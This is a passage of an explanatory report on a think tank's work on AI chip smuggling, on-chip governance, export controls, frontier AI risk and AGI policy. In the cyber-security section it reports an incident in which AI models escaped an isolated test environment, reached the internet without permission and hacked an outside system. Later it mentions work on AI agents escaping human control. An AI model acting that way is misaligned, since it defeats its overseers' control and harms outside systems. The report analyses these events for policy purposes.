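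Early press reports described sales of tens of chips at a time, but by June 2025, when *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) was published, reporters had found brokers who sold thousands. In one case, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company with a local website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that Nvidia's inspectors would find the chips there if they came. Some weeks later the chips went on to China. Other smugglers relabelled their shipments as tea or toys.

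The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, had about $55 million for enforcement in 2024 and one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. American law also gives exporters a reason not to look too closely, because prosecutors can bring criminal charges only for wilful violations.

### How many chips?

Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a plausible value for each unknown and calculates the total, producing a spread of possible totals.

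The simulation covered two routes. On one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers, so the authors multiplied the number of vendors by average sales per vendor. Press reports and the authors' searches had turned up about 70 vendors, and the simulation allowed for 38 to 150. It assumed that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month on average. On the other route, a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys in bulk from server makers and sends some of the chips on to China. The authors weighted the routes by probability and combined them.

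Sales per vendor are the least certain input to the estimate for the reseller route. The highest figure for monthly sales is nearly 60 times the lowest, compared with about four times for the number of vendors. The sales figures come from a few news stories, and reporters are more likely to hear of large deals. The Wall Street Journal could verify only 25 of the 70 vendors.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for single cards. Sellers who stated their stock had on average about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as cards. If every seller had that much, the total would be about 98,000. But some listings were probably fake, and stock on one date does not measure a year's sales. Grunewald and Fist called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Elsewhere they wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000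 smuggled chips, which is too confident for an estimate whose range starts at 10,000.

They estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. The other sources they considered were Huawei's chips and the weaker H20, which Nvidia could then sell to China legally.

Later trade figures also point to large-scale smuggling, though they cannot confirm the number for 2024. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found that the value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts goods by where they were made, so its figure includes servers that arrive through countries such as Malaysia. The customs category also covers ordinary servers, but servers from Malaysia and Indonesia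 averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many held AI chips. *No Red Flags* estimates this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

### The proposed remedies

Grunewald and Fist made six recommendations in 2025:

- Chip companies and their distributors should check buyers more thoroughly and tell BIS how they do it.
- Anyone who moves more than 100 controlled chips to a foreign place or owner should notify BIS within a month.
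- Chip designers should add software that lets owners prove where their chips are.
- Intelligence agencies should map the smuggling networks and share what they learn with BIS.
- Congress should reward whistleblowers and let private citizens sue violators for part of the penalty.
- Congress should raise the BIS budget from $191 million to the $313 million that the White House had requested.

The location check would time how long a chip takes to answer a query from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key, or another computer could reply in its place. A slow answer proves little, because the network may be congested. The check can therefore show that a chip in Singapore is outside China, but it cannot show that a chip that doesn't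 answer is in China. If a sizeable batch of chips stopped answering, the chip designer would investigate and inform BIS.

### *Secure, Governable Chips*

The most ambitious proposal had come earlier, in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Fist wrote with Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers. They thought export controls were "lackluster as a stand-alone solution" and that controls broad enough to work would hurt American companies and encourage foreign customers to build supply chains without them. They wanted the chips themselves to enforce some of the rules, an approach CNAS (2024) called "on-chip governance" when it announced the report.

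The central part would be a security module, a small protected circuit on the chip or beside it. It would work in four steps:

1. When the chip starts, the module checks that its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) is up to date and carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. The module looks for a valid operating licence, a signed digital permit that expires and needs renewal.
3. If either check fails, the module stops the chip from working. A smuggled or stolen chip would fail when its licence ran out.
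4. If both succeed, the firmware can enforce limits on use, for example on how many chips may work together. It can also prove to a distant authority what software the chip is running, a technique called remote attestation.

The module needs a secret key that nobody can read out or copy, memory that an attacker cannot roll back to an older state, and protection against physical tampering. Much of this already exists. Apple uses similar features to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

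These features mostly protect an owner from outsiders, whereas on-chip governance must withstand attacks by the owner, who has physical access to the chip and may have help from state laboratories. An attacker might find a flaw in the firmware, extract the secret key, or steal the key that signs the licences. A country could also use older chips that lack the module, or chips from other makers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that firmware-based controls could be vulnerable to physical attacks on a single point of failure. The paper proposes thousands of small security blocks across each chip that would each check for permission separately.

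Aarne, Fist and Withers expected research and development to take 18 months to four years, depending on how determined an attacker the chip had to resist. They expected widespread use to take about four more years. They wanted the White House to set up a group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology to coordinate policy. According to IAPS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, they also proposed advance market commitments, in which the government promises companies future sales if they make their chips more secure.

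### The objections

Nvidia has opposed controls built into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips should have no backdoors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile states would find and exploit them. He compared such features to the Clipper Chip, a device with built-in government access to encrypted calls that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s and later abandoned. Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, so customers' distrust was already a commercial problem.

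The CNAS authors had anticipated this objection and written that their mechanisms require neither secret monitoring nor a backdoor. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is and gives the designer no access to the owner's data. Grunewald and Fist added that the owner decides when to run it, although they also suggested that BIS could make regular checks a condition of importing the chips, which would leave the owner little choice. This is a good answer on privacy, but it is weaker for the operating licences in the 2024 report, because a chip that stops when its licence expires has an off-switch controlled by whoever can issue or withhold licences.

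Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also objected to the controls themselves. In May 2025 he called them a failure that had roughly halved Nvidia's share of the Chinese market and spurred on its Chinese competitors. In CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), Fist and his colleagues had already accepted that broad controls harm American companies. They argued that controls are hard to target while exporters and officials lack reliable information about the chips, and proposed better information as the remedy. Grunewald and Fist thought demand in the United States was strong enough for Nvidia to sell to customers there instead of doubtful ones in Asia. Those sales would address lost revenue in the short run but not Huang's point about Chinese competitors.

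Many commentators took the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 as proof that the controls had failed. Grunewald and Fist answered that DeepSeek had trained its models on H800s, chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023 and that were only 10% to 30% less powerful than those available elsewhere. They also quoted DeepSeek's founder, who had called the ban on advanced chips the company's real problem.

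### Egan and access from abroad

Janet Egan worked on which countries should have American chips and who should be able to use them remotely. According to the CNAS page *Janet Egan*, she had been a director in the Australian prime minister's department and the first director of policy in Australia's Office of Supply Chain Resilience. In 2023 she and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, much as banks identify account holders. Cloud companies can cut off a customer at any time, a form of control that exporters lose once they ship a chip.

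In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. Close allies could have bought freely, most other countries would have faced limits, and China would have remained barred. The rule also covered some AI models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

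Egan and Spencer Michaels wrote "Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion" for the debate over what should replace it. Egan (2025) followed in July with a longer report on global compute. She wanted the United States to partner with friendly countries building data centres, so that they would use American technology. In its summary, CNAS (2025) emphasised the other half of her argument, that keeping or even expanding chip controls could preserve the American lead in compute.

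The two halves are hard to combine in Southeast Asia, where some countries that want American data centres are also on the smuggling routes. A Chinese company can also legally use a data centre there without smuggling chips.

### Megaspeed and the remote access rule

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, became the best-known example of both problems. It bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for $4.6 billion or more, and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. American officials also suspect that some of the chips went to China. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of its chips, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips after visiting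 more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Huang admitted to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese agent. He resigned but returned as chief executive within two weeks. Grunewald wrote about the scandal in his own newsletter, not for CNAS, and estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI compute.

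BIS issued a rule on remote access that month. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure for chips, or roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting work among sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

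The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It repeals most of the diffusion rule. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues write that a gap remains, because a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

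On 23 November, the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, its export blacklist (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. After years of saying there was no evidence of smuggling, he told the chairman, Tim Scott, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

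Huang's admission supports what Fist and Grunewald had argued since 2023, that chip smuggling was real and would continue. It does not establish how many chips were smuggled.

### From proposals to policy

Several of the program's ideas have reached Congress or the White House, but the dates make it hard to credit CNAS with them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require location verification on restricted chips within six months and require exporters to report any chip that stopped confirming its location. The bill came 16 months after *Secure, Governable Chips* but a month before Grunewald and Fist's second paper, which cites it. A Senate bill to reward whistleblowers also came before the second paper, and the White House itself requested the proposed budget increase.

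In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to explore location verification. Chilukuri, Scharre, Egan and five colleagues had written recommendations for that plan, and CNAS (2024) had cited the first smuggling paper in formal comments on the chip export rules, published in February 2024. Officials therefore had the program's arguments, along with those of IAPS and others who wanted similar measures. Intelligence support for BIS had made less progress by September 2025, when CNAS (2025) complained in a commentary that the government's resources for it were "scattered and underused".

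Congress was still debating chip security in late 2026. *Megaspeed Proves Congress Must Act on Chip Security*, an opinion piece published by RealClearPolitics on 19 November, called for legislation. The House had passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January, and SemiAnalysis still listed it as pending in December.

The remote access rule closes a gap that CNAS had described more than three years earlier. However, BIS (2026) attributed the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and did not mention CNAS. The rule also came out during the Megaspeed scandal, which is a more immediate explanation for its timing.

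Fist and Egan, who did much of this work, are now adjuncts. By June 2025 Fist was director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science and innovation. CNAS still listed Egan as a senior fellow in May 2026.

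## Frontier AI risk, AGI and the AI Policy Lab, 2023 to 2026

Chip controls can limit who trains a powerful AI model, but governments also have to decide what to do about the models themselves. That question became pressing in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 30 November 2023, CNAS (2023) announced an AI Governance Forum to discuss it. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was to chair the forum.

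The forum had 24 other members. Seven worked for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, which build advanced AI or supply its computing power. Others came from universities, military contractors and groups worried about AI risk. One was Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which that March had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

CNAS also runs a multiyear research project on AI risk, with funding from Coefficient Giving. According to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, the project covers AI assistance with cyber attacks and biological weapons, AI agents that escape human control, failures of military AI, Chinese decision-making, and the use of compute and economic policy to steer how AI develops. The intended audience is the national security policy community, according to a CNAS job notice, *Associate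 Fellow*. The Tech Program shares the project with three other CNAS programs (Defense, Indo-Pacific Security, and Energy, Economics and Security), so a CNAS report on AI risk may come from outside the Tech Program.

The project was once called "AI Safety and Stability", as an older version of CNAS's *America's AI Leadership* shows. After the spring of 2025, CNAS replaced "Safety" with "Security" and renamed the Governance Forum the AI Leadership Forum. The new names suited the vocabulary of the Trump administration, whose Commerce Department had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

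### Scharre's projections and compute thresholds

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) projected that if current trends continued, developers would be training frontier models with about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, by the late 2020s or early 2030s. This would require only more data and computation, not a scientific breakthrough, and he thought large technology companies could pay for it themselves.

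Better training methods would contribute an equal gain. Scharre combined both gains in a measure called effective compute, which is the amount of computation the old methods would have needed to get the same result. If developers use 1,000 times more compute and their methods become 1,000 times more efficient, effective compute grows a million-fold.

In the headline of its press release, CNAS (2024) restated this as models becoming "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030". That is a much stronger claim, because performance rises far more slowly than compute. Under the scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a million times more compute only about halves a language model's prediction error, though some useful skills improve faster.

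Scharre also examined how quickly the cost of training a model of a given ability falls. Better algorithms were halving the compute needed for the same performance every eight or nine months, which reduces it to a hundredth or less over five years. Chips also deliver more computation per dollar each year. Combining both effects, Scharre estimated that the training cost falls roughly 1,000-fold in five years. Even if only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, many more could soon afford to match earlier frontier models. Chip controls can slow this for a country that cannot buy the newest hardware, but they don't affect the savings from better algorithms.

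This is a problem for rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a model at that threshold had a dangerous skill, then by Scharre's figures a developer could train an equally skilled model five years later with 10^24 operations and would not have to report it. Meanwhile, more ordinary commercial models would cross the threshold as developers used more compute.

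Regulators could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would stop covering models with a dangerous skill once that skill was no longer new. Training compute also doesn't account for the gains developers get by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, but European and Californian law still use compute thresholds, so these problems remain. Compute is a reasonable first filter for deciding which models to test, but it is a poor measure of danger on its own.

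Costs have continued to fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Scharre's figure works out to about fourfold a year. The figures differ because Epoch AI measured what users pay to run a model, while Scharre measured what developers pay to train one. A company can use a large model to teach a small one that is much cheaper to run, but this doesn't make the large model any cheaper to train. The price of use matters more for criminals who rent a model from its developer, while the cost of training matters more for a government that wants a model nobody else can switch off.

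### Catastrophe, biology and cyber attacks

Bill Drexel, then a fellow in the program, and Caleb Withers, who had joined it as a research assistant, wrote two reports in 2024 on how AI might cause a disaster. "Catalyzing Crisis", published in June, was a primer for officials who had heard many claims about AI catastrophe and had no way to sort them. They separated four sources of danger: new capabilities, technical flaws that make AI hard to predict or direct, the use of AI inside complex systems, and the conditions in which developers work, such as pressure to release a product before a rival does. The third resembles Scharre's earlier argument about accidents with autonomous weapons. The scheme helps officials match remedies to dangers, but it does not show how likely each danger is.

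Drexel and Withers published their second report, "AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks", in August. It dealt partly with states and other advanced actors, which might in theory use AI to optimise a biological weapon to harm a particular population or region. They called this speculative but took it seriously because armies avoid such weapons partly out of concern that disease will spread to their own side, and a more precise weapon would weaken that restraint.

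To gauge the risk from less skilled attackers, they wanted officials to watch how well general AI models could give instructions for advanced laboratory work. They also recommended watching automated "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers and reduce the need for practical skill.

The evidence from 2026 supports their caution about novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But the models dated from mid-2025, and developers have since become more worried. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, treats that model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known biological or chemical weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's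 *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in November the company judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. None of this bears directly on the idea of a weapon aimed at one population, which remains speculative.

In 2025 Drexel turned from accidents and terrorism to competition between states. "Promethean Rivalry" compared AI's likely effect on world politics in this century with that of nuclear weapons in the last. The comparison conveys the stakes but can mislead, because a country can threaten others with a nuclear bomb as soon as it has one, but must put AI to work in thousands of firms and offices before gaining much power from it.

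Withers's "Tipping the Scales", published in September 2025, examined whether new AI capabilities could upset the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Both sides gain from software that finds flaws in other software, because defenders can repair the flaws and attackers can exploit them. Attackers have an advantage when finding a flaw is quick but repairing it everywhere is slow, as it often is in hospitals, power companies and other places that run old systems.

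Seven months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that only the best human experts could still beat it at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Federation of American Scientists notice *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* cites this as a sign that scenarios long treated as hypothetical had become less so. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked into an outside system. In a CNAS commentary, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan called it a "warning shot" and the first such incident to become public.

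Withers was therefore right that the capabilities would arrive soon. It is less clear whether they have shifted the balance toward attackers, since defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

### *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published by Egan, Michaels and Withers in November 2025, is the program's most detailed advice to the federal government on frontier AI. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate money, funded it. The title responds to Vice President JD Vance's warning that too much regulation would paralyse a promising technology.

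Egan and her colleagues noted that private owners hold almost 94% of American AI compute and that most of the people who understand the technology work for a handful of companies. But those companies lack the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to protect the public from the worst risks. Although they already share some information with the government voluntarily, Egan and her colleagues expected this to become less reliable as the companies had more to lose from openness.

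The three also responded to the objection that rules should wait for evidence. They agreed that early rules would rest mostly on projections, but argued that safeguards take time to develop, so a government that waits for proof may have none ready when the proof arrives. They added that a serious accident could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had turned it against nuclear power. They proposed building the government's ability to notice and respond to danger before deciding on heavy regulation.

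| Aim | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Know what AI can do | Make CAISI the lead agency on AI risk and fund it properly; protect whistleblowers at AI companies; plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail |
| Change policy quickly | Set up a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council; prepare contingency plans; report regularly to Congress; coordinate with allies |
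| Respond to incidents | Bring AI companies into federal incident plans and exercises; review each incident afterwards; discuss emergency response with other countries, including adversaries |

Parts of this have since happened in some form. CAISI began working on the security of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) praised that choice in a formal comment in March. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In early June, after months of resisting federal oversight of AI, the administration signed an executive order and a national security memorandum on the subject. The podcast *Trump's New AI Policies* (Fedasiuk and Parcover, 2026) discusses them.

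The closest equivalent to the proposed working group was the "Super Intelligence Force", which the White House launched in the autumn to carry out an accord with six frontier AI developers, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Under the plan, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a body to regulate themselves on safety and security. Egan and colleagues had wanted the science office and the National Security Council in charge, with compulsory testing as a fallback. Self-regulation would leave more of the judgement to the companies, whose incentives were the problem Egan and colleagues had started from.

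Contingency planning appears to have made the least progress. In June 2026 the Commerce Department resorted to export rules to restrict two Anthropic models. A prepared plan might have offered an option between a complete shutdown and no action. It is also hard to credit CNAS with the steps the administration did take, because the release of Mythos Preview in April gave officials a strong independent reason to act.

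### The disagreement over AGI

CNAS publications differ over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, should guide policy. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a Center Square commentary that also appears on the CNAS website, makes the sharpest case that it should not. It praised the administration's AI Action Plan for never mentioning the term, and argued that AGI has no clear definition and distracts governments from the practical work of deploying AI well. It also argued that AI companies' alarming forecasts bring them more users, data and revenue.

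The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another commentary on the CNAS site, drew a different lesson from the same uncertainty in December. It argued that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible or whether people could control it. But an AI that could improve its own design might advance to superintelligence before anyone noticed, so governments should take precautions against the worst outcomes while they still can. It also urged humility and criticised a debate that offered only optimists and "doomers".

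The first commentary is right that AGI makes a bad legal trigger, because regulators could argue for years about whether a system qualifies. But that is a less convincing reason to ignore the capabilities the term refers to. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 did harm whether or not they were generally intelligent. Rules based on particular abilities, such as hacking or acting for days without supervision, address the danger without requiring agreement on what counts as AGI.

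CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, also avoids the quarrel, by assuming that AGI is imminent or already exists instead of making a forecast. It examines how AGI would change the rivalry between the United States and China. It finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for Chinese researchers that it is in Silicon Valley.

The report's main argument is that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate the other. It would still have to turn the technology into power, and the AGI would have to do valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives. The report describes five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and political upheaval. The last two could hurt the country that built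 AGI first. The report is a useful correction to "Promethean Rivalry" and its comparison with nuclear weapons.

The recommendations are hard to reconcile. The report says the United States should open diplomatic channels on AGI with China and find a technically sound way to track progress towards it. It also recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. The report says that rivalry and coordination will be in constant tension, which policymakers should manage. But if China expects sabotage or theft, it has good reason to hide its progress, which would make both the talks and the tracking more difficult.

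Scharre published "The AGI Moment" on 21 September 2026. According to CNAS, he starts from the steady progress of general-purpose AI towards human-level performance and adds that what an age of AI will mean "is not yet clear". In 2024 he had written mostly about inputs such as chips and training costs. In this report he wrote directly about AGI, which policymakers had been told to stop obsessing over in one commentary on the CNAS site.

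Another CNAS report, "Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control", deals with the extreme case, AI that people could no longer bring back under their control. Ten years earlier, Scharre had worried about a weapon that did damage until somebody corrected it, whereas the fear here is that correction might become impossible.

### The AI Policy Lab and the staff in December 2026

On 10 November 2026 CNAS launched the AI Policy Lab, which it described as "a major expansion" of more than a decade of work on AI and national security. According to the release, carried by Targeted News Service, the lab is meant to deepen the centre's AI research and add to its expertise. CNAS lists the lab as a research area separate from the Technology and National Security Program. The program's page now lists biotechnology, quantum science and China's digital exports as its own lines of work,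 which suggests that some AI research may move to the lab.

The expansion had begun by December 2025, when CNAS (2025) announced three appointments to its AI work. Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology, became a senior fellow. James Sanders came from Epoch AI, where he had studied trends in AI capabilities, and Liam Epstein came from Cambridge, where he had organised courses on AI safety. Nathaniel Fick, the first American ambassador for cyberspace and a former chief executive of CNAS, returned as a distinguished senior fellow in February 2026 (CNAS, 2026).

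By December 2026, several people who wrote the program's main AI reports had left its full-time staff. CNAS's *Technology & National Security* lists Egan, Sanders and Scanlon as adjuncts, like Fist before them. Chilukuri is still director, and Remler and Constanza Vidal Bustamante are senior fellows. Remler works mainly on Chinese AI, and his report "Red Lines" calls advanced Chinese systems a serious and growing threat to American security. Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting fellow, has written on the rule about remote access to chips. Elika Somani is a fellow, and Maria Dooling is an associate fellow for AI Security and Stability.

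Drexel was still at CNAS in March 2025, when he contributed to *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* by Chilukuri, Depp and others (2025), which gave the center's advice on the administration's AI plan. The program no longer lists him. Withers, who was a policy analyst in the New Zealand government before studying security at Georgetown, was a research associate at CNAS by November 2025. He and Ben Hayum are now the program's two AI policy researchers.
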